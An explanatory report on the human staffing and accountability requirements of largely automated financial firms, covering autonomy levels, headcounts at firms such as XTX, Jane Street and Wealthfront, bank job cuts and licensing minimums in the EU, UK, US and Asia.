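# Human staffing and accountability requirements for largely automated financial firms

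## What counts as a largely automated financial firm

A largely automated financial firm is a licensed bank, broker, asset manager or adviser in which software makes or carries out most routine decisions. People set the software's limits, handle exceptions and answer for the results. High-frequency trading firms have worked roughly this way for two decades, and automated investment advisers ("robo-advisers") for more than one. AI agents, systems that plan a task and carry it out with the help of other software, now extend automation to some work that once required many office staff. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a note by Ruppert for the US brokers' regulator FINRA, lists six types of agent that its member firms have begun to explore, including agents that execute trades, watch for market manipulation and run whole business workflows.

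A lender with six employees, whose software approves or refuses several thousand loans a day, still needs a person who can answer to the regulator for its lending. On 24 November 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which sets out its expectations for companies that build or deploy AI agents. Regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA worries most about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale, which roughly describes the daily work of a largely automated firm. Such a firm therefore needs people, and the practical question is how many, and which requirement sets the number.

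### The licence and the people behind it

A licence is a regulator's permission to carry on a defined financial activity as a business. The UK calls it authorisation; in the United States it may be a charter or a registration. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA's board known as the Mills Review, sets out the UK test. A firm needs authorisation if it carries on a specified activity in relation to a specified product "by way of business", which means continuously and for commercial purposes. The test applies whatever technology the firm uses, so software that arranges a mortgage faces the same test as a human broker. Albu reports that the FCA expects some agent products to need authorisation from the first day and others to need it only later.

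A company normally holds the licence. Individuals can hold some licences, as sole traders in financial advice do, but not a licence to run a UK bank. A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Software can do none of these things in its own name. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one company director to be a natural person, and Delaware's corporate statute requires every director to be one. Regulators also have reason to insist on people, because they can fine a company or take away its licence, but only a human can be interviewed or banned from the industry.

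Those humans hold a few standard posts. The board sets the strategy, decides how much risk the firm may take, appoints the chief executive and is ultimately responsible for the firm. A compliance officer checks that the firm follows the rules and deals with the regulator. Risk staff measure what the firm could lose and tell the business when it exceeds its limits. Larger firms organise this work into "three lines of defence", in which the business manages its own risks, compliance and risk staff check the business, and internal auditors check both. Mills expects AI to do work in all three lines. That may save a good deal of labour, but a firm that used one model both to make loans and to audit them would lose most of the benefit of separate lines.

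The kinds of firm differ in what they do with other people's money:

- A bank takes deposits and lends on its own account. Its failure hurts depositors and can spread to other banks, so it faces the heaviest rules on capital and governance.
- A broker carries out clients' orders to buy and sell securities and often holds their money or assets while it does so.
- An asset manager decides what to buy and sell for its clients within an agreed mandate, usually while a separate custodian holds the assets.
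- An adviser recommends, and the client decides.

American law uses "investment adviser" for asset managers as well as for people who give advice. There are also proprietary trading firms, which trade only their own money. They have no clients, which matters a great deal for staffing.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation means that a machine performs a step that a person used to perform. Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person's involvement. The two often increase together, but Mills gives an example in which they do not. A lender that already assesses loan applications automatically adds AI to the assessment, and the human role stays the same.

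It helps to look at how automation changes staffing. If a lender's old software scored every application against fixed rules without human review, replacing the rules with an AI model may improve decisions, but it won't reduce the number of underwriters, because they left when the rules were introduced. In small-business lending, an underwriter may still read each set of accounts and decide. If a system starts reading the accounts and recommending decisions, and the underwriter reviews only the difficult cases, the underwriter's role changes and the lender can manage with fewer people.

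Mills took the underlying idea from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which a system's designers intend it to operate without user involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, while a simple program that runs calculations unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy. A better model therefore does not by itself reduce the number of staff at a financial firm. Someone must also decide to let the model run unattended, and the rules must allow that decision.

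Under this definition, a largely automated firm need not use modern AI. A market maker, which quotes prices to buyers and sellers all day, qualifies even if its algorithms are fifteen years old, so long as no person decides the individual trades. A wealth manager whose two hundred advisers draft their letters with a chatbot does not qualify, since the advisers still make each recommendation. A two-person advice firm that sends its paperwork to a contractor's clerks does not qualify either, because humans still do the work elsewhere. A company that sells AI models to banks but carries on no regulated activity itself has no financial licence and falls outside the definition.

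Big banks are harder to classify. Their payments and card-fraud checks run with almost no human involvement, while people negotiate the corporate loans and settle the disputes. Such a bank is largely automated by number of decisions, but perhaps not by money at stake. For staffing purposes, it makes more sense to classify each line of business than the whole bank. A new firm has an easier time because it can choose its design before it hires anyone. Some of the people Mills consulted are already working out how to build an "AI-native" financial firm from scratch.

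### The autonomy spectrum

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the grading of automation to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. The Mills Review's autonomy spectrum has five levels, each named after the role left to the human. The table illustrates each level with the review's examples from one job, a bank's checks for money laundering.

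| Level | Human role | Who does what | Money-laundering checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person works and uses AI as a tool | An analyst asks AI to summarise a customer's identity file |
| 2 | Collaborator | The person and AI work together | An investigator and AI build a case file and test hypotheses |
| 3 | Consultant | AI leads or recommends; the person guides | AI sorts the alerts and proposes which to escalate; people set the risk appetite |
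| 4 | Approver | AI prepares; the person authorises | AI investigates and drafts a report of suspicious activity; an analyst approves the filing |
| 5 | Observer | AI acts within limits; the person monitors | AI pursues investigations and adapts its methods; people watch for declining accuracy |

In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, a person has less power to step in as the agent's autonomy increases. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any moment. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to edit the work directly. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets a condition that calls for approval. An observer has only activity logs and an emergency off switch.

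Mills's version is looser than the original scheme. At level 4, his examples have a person approving every filing or code release, whereas an approver in the original scheme sees only the risky ones. A bank that files ten thousand reports a year needs far more analysts to approve all of them than to approve only the risky ones. At level 3, he writes in one place that the human decides and in another that the human gives guidance. The level is therefore a useful label for the human role, but calculating a staffing number also requires knowing which cases go to a person.

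Most firms are still near the bottom of the scale. Mills finds that people in early deployments have mostly remained operators or collaborators, with software development further along. More than half of industry respondents are piloting or deploying AI agents, mostly in a limited scope and under human oversight. His evidence comes from consumer finance, and Kirk, Toms and colleagues caution in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that wholesale firms, which include many trading firms and hedge funds, should not assume the findings apply to them. The five roles describe these firms' work well enough, but the Review's judgements about where regulation is under strain may not fit them.

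The older terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" don't correspond exactly to the levels. A system with a human in the loop needs a person's approval before it acts, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself within limits as a person monitors it and can intervene. Level 4 in Mills's version is the clearest example of a human in the loop, and level 5 is the closest match for a human on the loop.

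The choice between having a human in the loop and on the loop changes how many staff a firm needs. If a lender makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs three minutes to approve each one, the approvals take 500 hours a day, which requires about seventy people. If the system decides by itself and passes on only 1% of cases, at twenty minutes each, the work falls to about 33 hours, which five people can do. Staff numbers grow with the volume of business when humans are in the loop, but with the number of exceptions when they are on the loop. A firm can reduce exceptions by improving its software or restricting what it offers.

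Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. They want firms to allocate responsibility for the whole process, not just check individual outputs. Mills takes a similar view. He wants a firm to specify what the person in the loop is expected to do, what information that person receives and when he or she can intervene. A clerk who clicks "approve" seventy times an hour is technically in the loop but probably adds very little.

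### Five sources of a staffing floor

A staffing floor is the fewest people a firm needs to meet a given requirement. Five things can set one: work that machines cannot yet do, licensing rules, personal accountability, supervision duties and client demands.

People usually think of a firm's minimum staffing as the number of people needed to do the work, and this is the minimum that AI lowers. Mills expects routine and reversible tasks to run without a person, while complex complaints, disputed transactions and suspected fraud are more likely to keep human approval or review. The boundary between the two groups is moving fast. He cites measurements by the research group METR showing that the longest software task leading models could finish alone rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The models complete tasks of those lengths only about half the time, which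 is too unreliable for a bank to release payments. Still, a firm that bases its staffing on the limits of last year's software will probably hire too many people.

Better models alone do not lower the remaining floors. Licensing rules specify who a firm must have in place to get and keep a licence, such as directors and a compliance officer. Personal accountability rules require named people to answer for defined parts of the business, and one person can credibly answer for only so much. Mills judges that the UK's regime for senior managers works well up to level 3 and comes under growing pressure above it. Supervision duties require a person to review certain things, such as a broker's trading or a credit refusal that the customer disputes. Clients can ask for more than any regulator does. For example, a pension fund may refuse to invest with a manager whose founder both picks and values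 the investments, even where the law would allow it.

A firm has to meet all five requirements at once, but the same person can often count towards several. For example, a director may also be the accountable person for trading and the supervisor who reviews the day's orders. The firm therefore needs at least as many people as the largest single requirement, and exactly that many where people can combine roles freely.

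An asset manager might have only enough human work for two people. Its licence requires two, accountability three and supervision two, but its institutional clients will not invest in a firm with fewer than seven. The firm therefore needs seven people, the largest of these numbers, even if better software halves the work. It can employ fewer only if it persuades those clients to accept a smaller staff or finds other clients. By contrast, a consumer lender that needs forty people to handle complaints, and no more than five for any other reason, can save on salaries as its software improves until it has five people left.

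A firm may need more people than the highest floor for two reasons. First, the floors use different units. Work is measured in hours, which a firm can add up as full-time equivalents (each equal to one person's full working time), while licences and accountability attach to named people. A compliance officer with one day's work a week therefore still counts as one person. Second, some roles cannot be combined. Under the segregation of duties, the person who carries out a transaction may not also check or settle it, so a firm with enough work for only one person may still need a second.

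## How many people today's most automated firms employ

The best-known highly automated financial firms employ hundreds or thousands of people. XTX Markets, a London trading firm whose machine-learning models forecast the prices of more than 50,000 financial instruments, has over 250 employees and trades more than $250bn a day. Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund manager, has about 300 employees. Wealthfront, a robo-adviser that invests savings and places cash with banks for Americans, had 391 full-time employees at the end of January 2026.

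The minimum number of people needed to run a type of business is no higher than the headcount of a firm already running one. XTX trades $250bn a day with roughly 250 people. It may be able to manage with far fewer, but it earns billions of pounds a year, so it has little reason to test this.

Headcount also varies widely among firms in the same line of business. Jane Street and Optiver are electronic market makers like XTX, yet Jane Street has 3,500 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026), and Optiver had 2,233 in 2025. Jane Street has grown from 2,631 employees at the end of 2023, a figure that The Star's *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul* (2024) took from documents the firm gave its debt investors.

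Among banks, the closest equivalents are MYbank and WeBank, two Chinese lenders without branches. MYbank, whose largest shareholder is the payments company Ant Group, describes its small-business lending as "3-1-0", meaning three minutes to apply, one second to decide and zero human involvement. The zero refers only to the individual loan decision. The internet company Tencent holds 30% of WeBank. *Gap in China's Private Bank Performance Widens as WeBank Dominates Profits* (An, 2026) puts WeBank's assets at CNY766.3bn ($112.7bn) at the end of 2025 and MYbank's at CNY504.6bn.

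WeBank's *Leading Digital Bank*, a brochure from about 2018, reports more than 1,700 staff, over half of them in IT, and more than 60 million users. By the end of 2025, the bank had provided credit to more than 1.8 million clients through a single small-business loan product launched in 2017, according to a WeBank press release. The table below uses the brochure's figures for both staff and customers, because the bank has had years to hire since then and dividing today's customers by the older staff count would give a meaningless ratio.

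By contrast, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had about 317,000 employees and $178bn of revenue in 2024, according to its annual report.

| Firm | Employees | Size of business | Per employee | Source for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTX Markets | Over 250 | $5.2bn revenue, 2025 | At most $21m revenue | eFinancialCareers |
| Jane Street | 3,500 | $39.6bn trading revenue, 2025 | $11.3m revenue | Bloomberg |
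| Optiver | 2,233 | €4.56bn net trading income, 2025 | €2.0m income | Optiver |
| Renaissance | 310 | $96.4bn assets managed | $311m assets | FINTRX |
| Wealthfront | 391 | $365m revenue, $94.1bn client assets, year to January 2026 | $0.93m revenue, $241m assets | Wealthfront |
| WeBank | Over 1,700 (about 2018) | Over 60m users (about 2018) | About 35,000 users | WeBank |
| JPMorgan Chase | About 317,000 | $178bn revenue, 2024 | $0.56m revenue | Annual report |

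### Why the ratios mislead

XTX's revenue per employee is about £16m ($21m), the highest in the table, based on 2025 revenue of £3.93bn and the group's own figure of over 250 employees. Finance Magnates' *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025* reports that XTX's core UK company employed 127 people at the end of 2025, up from 113 a year earlier. Dividing the revenue by 127 gives £31m per employee, but this is too high because, as eFinancialCareers explains, the £3.93bn is the revenue of three XTX companies, and only one of them published its headcount. That company's stated business is to protect and enhance the group's intellectual property.

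Jane Street's trading revenue per employee rose from $4.0m in 2023 to $11.3m in 2025, because revenue nearly quadrupled while staff grew by a third. Better software may explain some of this, but part of the revenue came from gains on shares the firm owned, which don't require more traders. Bloomberg's *Jane Street's Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) reported that investments in private companies and funds added about $830m to trading revenue in the third quarter of 2025, roughly 12% of the total. Most of that gain came from the AI company Anthropic. In the fourth quarter the firm took in $15.5bn, compared with an average of $8bn in the previous three quarters.

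Jane Street's trading revenue in 2025 was 11% higher than JPMorgan's, which implies about $35.7bn for the bank. Jane Street has 3,500 employees and JPMorgan has 317,000, but most of JPMorgan's employees have nothing to do with trading. They work in branches, process card payments, arrange mortgages or advise companies. A fair comparison would count only the people who trade and those who support them.

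Asset managers usually prefer to quote assets per employee, which come to $311m at Renaissance and $241m at Wealthfront. The two firms need very different staff, and the similarity of the ratios is mostly a coincidence. FINTRX's *Renaissance Technologies LLC*, a directory entry, lists 14 client accounts, all of them pooled funds. The average Wealthfront client holds about $66,000, which implies some 1.4 million clients, or about 3,600 per employee. Renaissance charges a share of its profits on top of a fee on assets, while Wealthfront charges 0.25% a year for its most popular portfolio.

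Assets can also grow without any change in the work. Renaissance managed $89.3bn with 300 employees in March 2024, according to Docoh's *Renaissance Technologies LLC*. A year later it reported about $92bn to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to WhaleWisdom's *Renaissance Technologies LLC*. The number of staff has hardly changed. Rising markets can increase a manager's assets per employee for years, even if its software never improves. The SEC's measure also counts assets bought with borrowed money, so borrowing more makes a fund's staff appear more productive.

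Headcount also depends on whose money the firm handles. XTX, Jane Street and Optiver trade mainly with their own capital, so they don't have to verify savers' identities or resolve account holders' complaints. A firm that manages other people's money needs more staff for the same volume of trading, partly because its clients insist on it.

Outside companies also do some of Wealthfront's work. Wealthfront earned about 74% of its revenue in the year to January 2026 from cash management, which spreads clients' deposits across a group of banks. R&T Deposit Solutions administers the arrangement. Green Dot Bank supplies the debit cards and cheque deposits, UMB Bank handles some of the electronic transfers, and RBC Clearing & Custody provides the money that Wealthfront lends against clients' securities. None of these companies' employees are counted in the 391. A bank that did all this work itself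 would have a worse ratio even if it were equally automated.

These distortions make the ratios of little use for ranking firms by how well they have automated. Absolute headcounts are more informative if they cover the whole group. They show that a few hundred people, with some help from suppliers, can run a very large trading firm, hedge fund manager or robo-adviser. They do not show how many of those people the firm could do without, which depends on what each person does.

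### What the remaining people do

At the quantitative firms, many of the staff improve the system that does the trading. Docoh counts 160 of Renaissance's 300 employees in March 2024 as working in investment advice or research. The other 140 do work such as operations, compliance, finance and much of the technology. The firm employs 90 people with doctorates in mathematics, physics, computer science and related fields. It could presumably keep trading for a while without most of its researchers, but other firms would gradually find the same patterns in prices and its profits would shrink. Renaissance therefore needs researchers to protect its profits, and a firm content with a simple strategy could employ far fewer.

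Wealthfront has 391 employees. About half are engineers, and none are salespeople or financial advisers. The company states in its annual report, "We only offer financial services that we can fully automate." This rule largely explains how so few people can serve so many clients. A bank that promised to discuss a divorce settlement or restructure a struggling business would need employees who could do so.

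Wealthfront's clients can still put questions to human "product specialists", and many people on the product support team hold professional qualifications in financial planning or investment analysis. The specialists also record why each client got in touch, and the product managers they report to use this information to change the product so that fewer clients need help. The company also has a financial crimes compliance team, whose work is harder to remove because American law requires brokers to designate an anti-money-laundering officer and report suspicious activity.

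AI agents are beginning to do parts of several of these jobs. According to Mills, whose review for the UK regulator set out the autonomy spectrum, the most established uses of AI in finance are internal: process automation, software engineering, data management and office work such as research and drafting. The most common client-facing use is customer support. As autonomy increases, he expects AI to write, test and prepare code for release while an engineer approves each release, and to draft regulatory returns for a senior manager to sign. At the far end of the spectrum, AI would settle customers' service requests from start to finish, while people review the quality of its work and any complaints.

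WeBank has gone further than most in treating software as staff. Its staff directory lists more than 80 "digital employees" beside humans, according to a WeBank press release, and they go through onboarding and performance reviews. They work in operations, risk management, customer service, knowledge management and technology. One helps investigate suspected fraud by gathering information from several internal systems. The count does not show how many human jobs the software has replaced, because a firm can create an agent for a five-minute task, and the fraud agent evidently still works alongside human investigators.

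Coding agents are likely to have the biggest effect on Wealthfront's staffing, since engineers are its largest group. If they halved the engineering work and the company cut staff to match, it would lose about a hundred people and still have nearly three hundred. It might well keep the engineers and build more products instead. It opened its mortgage service to clients in Colorado in April 2026, after an early trial that began in November 2025.

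AI also creates some work. Mills expects firms to need risk and compliance specialists who can challenge automated processes, and supervisors who can interpret how a system behaves. He cites a UK survey in which 75% of financial firms said AI was affecting the skills they sought in 2025. He adds that smaller firms may get cheaper tools but may have to spend proportionately more on governance, testing and managing suppliers. A ten-person firm has to test its model about as thoroughly as a thousand-person firm using the same model for the same purpose.

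### Adoption surveys and job cuts

Many financial firms use AI, but this does not mean that they need fewer people. A 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, found that 81% of firms were adopting AI at some level and that 40% had reached the more advanced stages of scaling it up or transforming the business with it. The highest figure for any front-office use was 74%, for AI-powered customer support. Mills quotes these percentages without the number of firms they are based on. A bank of 50,000 people in which one team uses a coding assistant could count as adopting AI "at some level", so the 40% is probably the better guide to where staffing might change.

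Several large banks have now attached numbers to their plans. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* gathered the announcements of May 2026:

- Nordea, the largest bank in the Nordic countries, plans to cut up to 1,500 jobs as it shifts tasks to AI.
- Standard Chartered plans to eliminate more than 15% of roles in its corporate functions by 2030.
- HSBC is looking into cutting about 20,000 jobs, on the assumption that AI will let it shrink its middle and back offices.

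The middle and back offices check, record and settle what client-facing staff have agreed. Goldman Sachs's chief operating officer, John Waldron, called his firm's operations a "human assembly line" ripe for automation. One would expect these departments to shrink first, because much of their work is repetitive and the bank can check the result against a record.

Even if the banks carry out every cut, they will still employ far more people than the firms in the first half of the table. HSBC employs about 210,000 people, so losing 20,000 would leave it with roughly 190,000. Nordea would lose about one job in twenty.

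The unions doubt that AI can do the work. Dorrit Brandt, who chairs the Danish finance workers' union Finansforbundet, said she could see no correlation between Nordea's announcement and what AI can do. Nordea replied that it would negotiate with unions where required and keep appropriate human oversight of critical processes. Bill Winters, Standard Chartered's chief executive, had to reassure staff after he spoke of replacing "lower-value human capital". Angelo Di Cristo of UNI Global Union, an international federation, expects a big wave of dismissals in the next few years. His warning is hard to reconcile with Brandt's objection, because if AI cannot do the work, banks that dismiss people will eventually have to hire replacements.

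In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia counted savings from a new voice bot before the bot had delivered them. The bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because the bot was reducing the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union said calls were in fact increasing. The bank reversed the decision and apologised.

Some observers outside the unions are also sceptical about large job cuts. Sebastien de Brouwer, deputy head of the European Banking Federation, an industry group, told Insurance Journal that predictions of half the workforce becoming redundant were "not at all what is happening in practice". He expects labour shortages, an ageing population and strong unions to push European banks to retrain people. J.P. Gownder of the research company Forrester argued that if AI were replacing large numbers of workers, productivity statistics would show a boom, which they do not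 yet. His argument is weaker for individual firms, because a few banks could cut thousands of jobs without much effect on national statistics.

Regulators may keep banks from cutting staff as fast as automation reduces the work. The European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the EU, wants people to check AI-assisted credit assessments at several points, not only at the end. Its digital finance expert Alain Otaegui said that the technology to fully automate customer identity checks already exists, but that banks should keep a minimum level of human monitoring.

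Several Chinese banks have automated heavily while still hiring. At nine large commercial banks, staff numbers generally edged up in 2025 while salaries fell (An, 2026, *Wages Plateau or Fall as Headcount Barely Rises at China's Joint-Stock Banks*). An attributes the pressure on pay to thinner lending margins and slower profit growth. Bank of Shanghai plans to add a net 5,000 people over five years. Its chairman, Gu Jianzhong, said he had thought about the decision for three days and felt torn (李, 2026, *我思考了三天，很纠结*).

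The same article shows how the mix of jobs can change while the total moves little. Postal Savings Bank of China had 7,414 technology staff at the end of 2025, up from 4,492 five years earlier, and it added 1,448 people in corporate banking in 2025. Shanghai Rural Commercial Bank reduced its total workforce that year, cutting managers by 25% and administrative staff by 17%, but employed nearly 5% more technology specialists. The jobs that grew were in building systems and selling to clients. Wealthfront has no salespeople, so part of the staffing difference between a large bank and a robo-adviser comes from how they win business.

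### Funds run by AI and firms built around it

Investors have backed firms built around AI before. Aidyia, a Hong Kong company, launched a fund in 2016 whose software chose all its share trades. Its chief scientist, Ben Goertzel, said the fund would keep trading even if everyone at the company died. Aidyia drew wide press coverage but never became a large manager. Sentient Technologies, an AI company in San Francisco, opened its own fund to outside investors at about the same time. The fund gained about 4% in 2017, and the company liquidated it in 2018.

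Both funds had automated the choice of what to buy, as Renaissance had largely done decades earlier. They still needed people to raise money, deal with brokers, keep the books and persuade investors to stay. AI agents can now do more of that office work than the software of 2016 could. But the agents do not guarantee good returns, and investors can withdraw from an automated fund as easily as from any other.

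The current term for a firm that designs its work around AI from the start is "AI-native". The start-up Catena Labs, whose co-founder Sean Neville also co-founded the digital currency company Circle, announced in May 2025 that it had raised $18m to build a regulated AI-native financial institution. The firms that spoke to Mills were still working out how to build one. Such a design is weak evidence about staffing until the firm has a licence, clients and some experience of things going wrong.

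The US investment platforms Robinhood and Public now let customers connect their own AI agents, which can trade for them according to criteria the customers set, as Mills describes. An agent may run a customer's whole portfolio, but it takes over the customer's work rather than that of the broker's employees, and the licensed broker keeps its own staff and obligations.

Hyperliquid Labs, which develops a crypto derivatives exchange, is the smallest well-known operation in this area. It had a core team of about eleven people in 2025, when the exchange was handling hundreds of billions of dollars of trades a month. The exchange's software matches orders and settles them on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. Users keep control of their own assets, and outside operators run some of the computers. The exchange grew without the licence that a conventional exchange or broker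 needs, so it falls outside the definition of a largely automated financial firm. It is the best available indication of how few people the technical work alone might require, because almost none of the other staffing requirements applied to it.

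## The minimum number of people a licence requires

A licensed firm must fill certain posts, whereas an unlicensed operation such as Hyperliquid can choose how many people it has. The firm's licensing floor is the smallest number of people who can lawfully fill those posts. This number is the same whether the firm does its work on paper or with AI agents.

A licence usually requires only a few people. In several countries, one person can run a licensed financial advice business. Investment firms and fund managers normally need two or three people, and an American national bank needs five directors. These figures include non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not work in the business, so a firm can have fewer employees than the minimum number of people its licence requires.

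Most of the figures in the table are set by law. Those marked "expected" are a regulator's published view of how many people are enough. A firm may argue for fewer, but it will probably struggle to persuade the regulator that is deciding its licence application.

| Place | Type of firm | Minimum | Which roles one person may combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Bank | Two executives and a chair | An executive may not also chair the board |
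| EU | Investment firm | Two people who direct the business, or one where national law allows | Most posts, if there is no conflict of interest |
| EU | Authorised fund manager | Two full-time people living in the EU | Normally not both investment and risk management |
| Ireland | Fund manager | Three full-time equivalents (expected) | Several management functions each |
| Luxembourg | Fund manager | Three full-time equivalents (expected) | A senior manager may sit on the board and manage risk |
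| UK | Bank | Chief executive, finance chief and chair, usually with a fourth person for compliance | Compliance and money laundering reporting |
| UK | Investment firm | Two, or one with alternative arrangements | Chief executive, compliance and money laundering reporting |
| UK | Financial adviser | One | All posts |
| US | National bank | Five directors | The bank's president is one of the directors |
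| US | Broker | Two qualified supervisors, or one in a one-person firm or with a waiver | Supervision, compliance, finance and operations, with limits |
| US | Investment adviser | One | The owner may be the compliance officer |
| Hong Kong | Broker or asset manager | Two approved supervisors for each licensed activity | The same two may cover several activities |
| Singapore | Fund manager | Two experienced professionals, or three if it serves retail investors (expected) | The professionals may also be directors |
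| Australia | Adviser or other licensee | No fixed number, but at least one responsible manager | All posts in a small firm |

### Banks

Since 1977, EU law has required at least two people at the head of a bank. The current rule, article 13 of the Capital Requirements Directive (*Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2013), allows a regulator to license a bank only if "at least two persons effectively direct the business".

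The two people who run an EU bank must both be executives. Four regional banks in the French group Crédit Agricole proposed their chairmen as the second person, alongside their chief executives, but the European Central Bank refused. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2018). A chairman oversees the management, so the same person cannot also help to run the bank. An EU bank therefore needs at least three people: two executives and a chair.

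American law sets a minimum number of directors instead of executives. Govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* requires every national bank (a bank with a federal charter) to have between five and 25 directors. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of these banks, can waive the upper limit but not the lower one. If a bank still has too few directors 30 days after a warning, the Comptroller may appoint a receiver to take it over.

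Each director must be a US citizen, own shares in the bank or its parent company with a face value of at least $1,000, and swear an oath to administer the bank diligently and honestly. Most directors must live in the bank's state or within 100 miles of its office. The Comptroller may waive the residence rule for any director and the citizenship rule for a minority of the board.

The bank's president must be one of the five directors, but the other four can be outsiders who attend board meetings. The bank must also name someone to coordinate its daily work against money laundering. A national bank could therefore meet these rules with two employees and four outside directors, although the Comptroller seems very unlikely to approve such a bank.

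The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, requires a UK bank to have a chief executive, a finance chief and a chair. The chief executive cannot normally also be the chair. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also requires someone to oversee compliance and a money laundering reporting officer, who receives staff reports about suspicious customers and decides which to pass to the authorities. One person can hold both FCA posts, so four people can fill all five.

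Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines, a small bank can put one person in charge of both risk and compliance, but the head of internal audit cannot run either.

### Investment firms and brokers

MiFID II, the EU's main law for investment firms, also requires two people who effectively direct the business. Unlike the banking rule, it lets a member state make an exception for an individual, or a company run by a single individual, as long as the firm has alternative arrangements for sound and prudent management. The directive does not list acceptable arrangements. One possibility is a standing agreement with a qualified outsider who takes over if the manager falls ill.

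The UK kept both the rule and the exception after it left the EU. An investment firm's chief executive needs the FCA's approval, and most firms also need approved people for compliance oversight and money laundering reporting. One person may hold all three posts, but compliance staff should not monitor their own business activities unless the firm is so small that separating compliance from the business would be disproportionate. A two-person firm can meet this standard if one director runs trading and the other handles compliance and money laundering reporting.

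An American broker must have at least two principals, people who are registered with FINRA and have passed an examination to supervise a securities business. Under FINRA's *1210. Registration Requirements*, they must be officers or partners of the firm. The broker must also have a principal financial officer, a principal operations officer, and a financial and operations principal, who is responsible for its financial reports and back office.

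Two people can usually hold all of these posts. FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* allows an introducing broker, which passes its clients' trades to another firm to settle, to give the three finance and operations posts to one person. A broker that settles its own trades must have separate financial and operations officers, although a small one can ask for a waiver. Some businesses also need specialist principals, such as an options principal if the broker trades options with the public, but the same two people can qualify by passing more examinations.

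The two-principal rule does not apply to a broker with only one "associated person". FINRA's by-laws essentially reserve this term for humans who own, run or work in the securities business, so AI agents do not count. A broker with one human and a hundred agents could operate with a single principal. If it hired a second human to talk to customers, both would have to be principals unless FINRA agreed otherwise, so the owner has a good reason to add another agent instead.

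FINRA can also waive the second principal for a firm with a very limited scope of business if the applicant shows "conclusively" that only one person should need to register as a principal. FINRA's *Two Principal Waiver Request* confirms that this person may also serve as the financial and operations principal. It describes the automatic exception as covering sole proprietorships, which is narrower than the wording of the rule. An incorporated one-person broker would therefore be wise to ask FINRA whether the exception covers it before applying.

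Hong Kong has no similar exception for companies. A licensed company must have two "responsible officers", supervisors approved by the Securities and Futures Commission, for each regulated activity. At least one must be an executive director, and at least one must be available at all times. The same two people can cover several activities, such as dealing in securities and managing assets, if they have the right experience and the roles do not conflict. The regulator also requires the company to name managers in charge of eight core functions, including risk, compliance and information technology, but a small company can divide all eight between its two responsible officers.

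### Fund managers

Managers of hedge funds, private equity funds and similar funds in the EU have faced a stricter two-person rule since April 2026. *Directive (EU) 2024/927 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires at least two natural persons to decide the conduct of the business. They must live in the EU and work full-time for the manager as employees, executives or board members. The earlier rule also required two people but not full-time work or EU residence.

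The Dutch regulator, the AFM, defines full-time as 36 hours a week in its *AIFMD II update* and says the requirement also covers managers of UCITS, the standard European funds for the public. It told managers that fell short to act, for example by appointing more senior people. The new rule changed less in Ireland and Luxembourg, where a large share of European funds are based. A&L Goodbody's *AIFMD 2 changes relating to delegation, authorisation, reporting and conflicts of interest* concludes that the rule does not exceed what the Irish regulator already expected, and CMS's *Implementation of AIFMD II in Luxembourg* finds that it confirms existing practice there.

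Very small managers can avoid the rule by registering under a lighter regime instead of seeking full authorisation. They qualify if they manage less than €100m of assets, or less than €500m if they don't borrow and investors cannot withdraw for five years. A founder with a €50m automated hedge fund might not need a second full-time person until the fund reaches €100m, although national law can be stricter.

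A manager with two full-time people also has to divide their work carefully, because EU law generally requires risk management to be separate from investment. This prevents the person who takes the risks from also measuring them. The natural arrangement is for one person to run the investments and the other to run risk and compliance. If either resigns, the manager is short of both a senior person and an independent check.

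Ireland and Luxembourg expect firms to have at least three full-time equivalents. The number comes from a 2017 opinion on firms moving to the EU after Brexit, issued by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators. As Osborne Clarke's *ESMA's opinion on investment management* explains, ESMA wanted at least three local full-time equivalents to work on investment, risk or the monitoring of outside contractors, and national regulators were to examine any firm with fewer more closely. Ireland and Luxembourg turned this threshold for extra scrutiny into a minimum.

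In a letter to the industry, the Central Bank of Ireland (2020) applied the minimum of three full-time equivalents to all fund management companies, including funds that manage themselves. Each of the three must be suitably qualified and senior enough for the role. The letter treats the minimum separately from the rule that certain directors and managers must live in Ireland. Two resident directors who each attend four meetings a year may satisfy the residence rule, but they add almost nothing towards the minimum.

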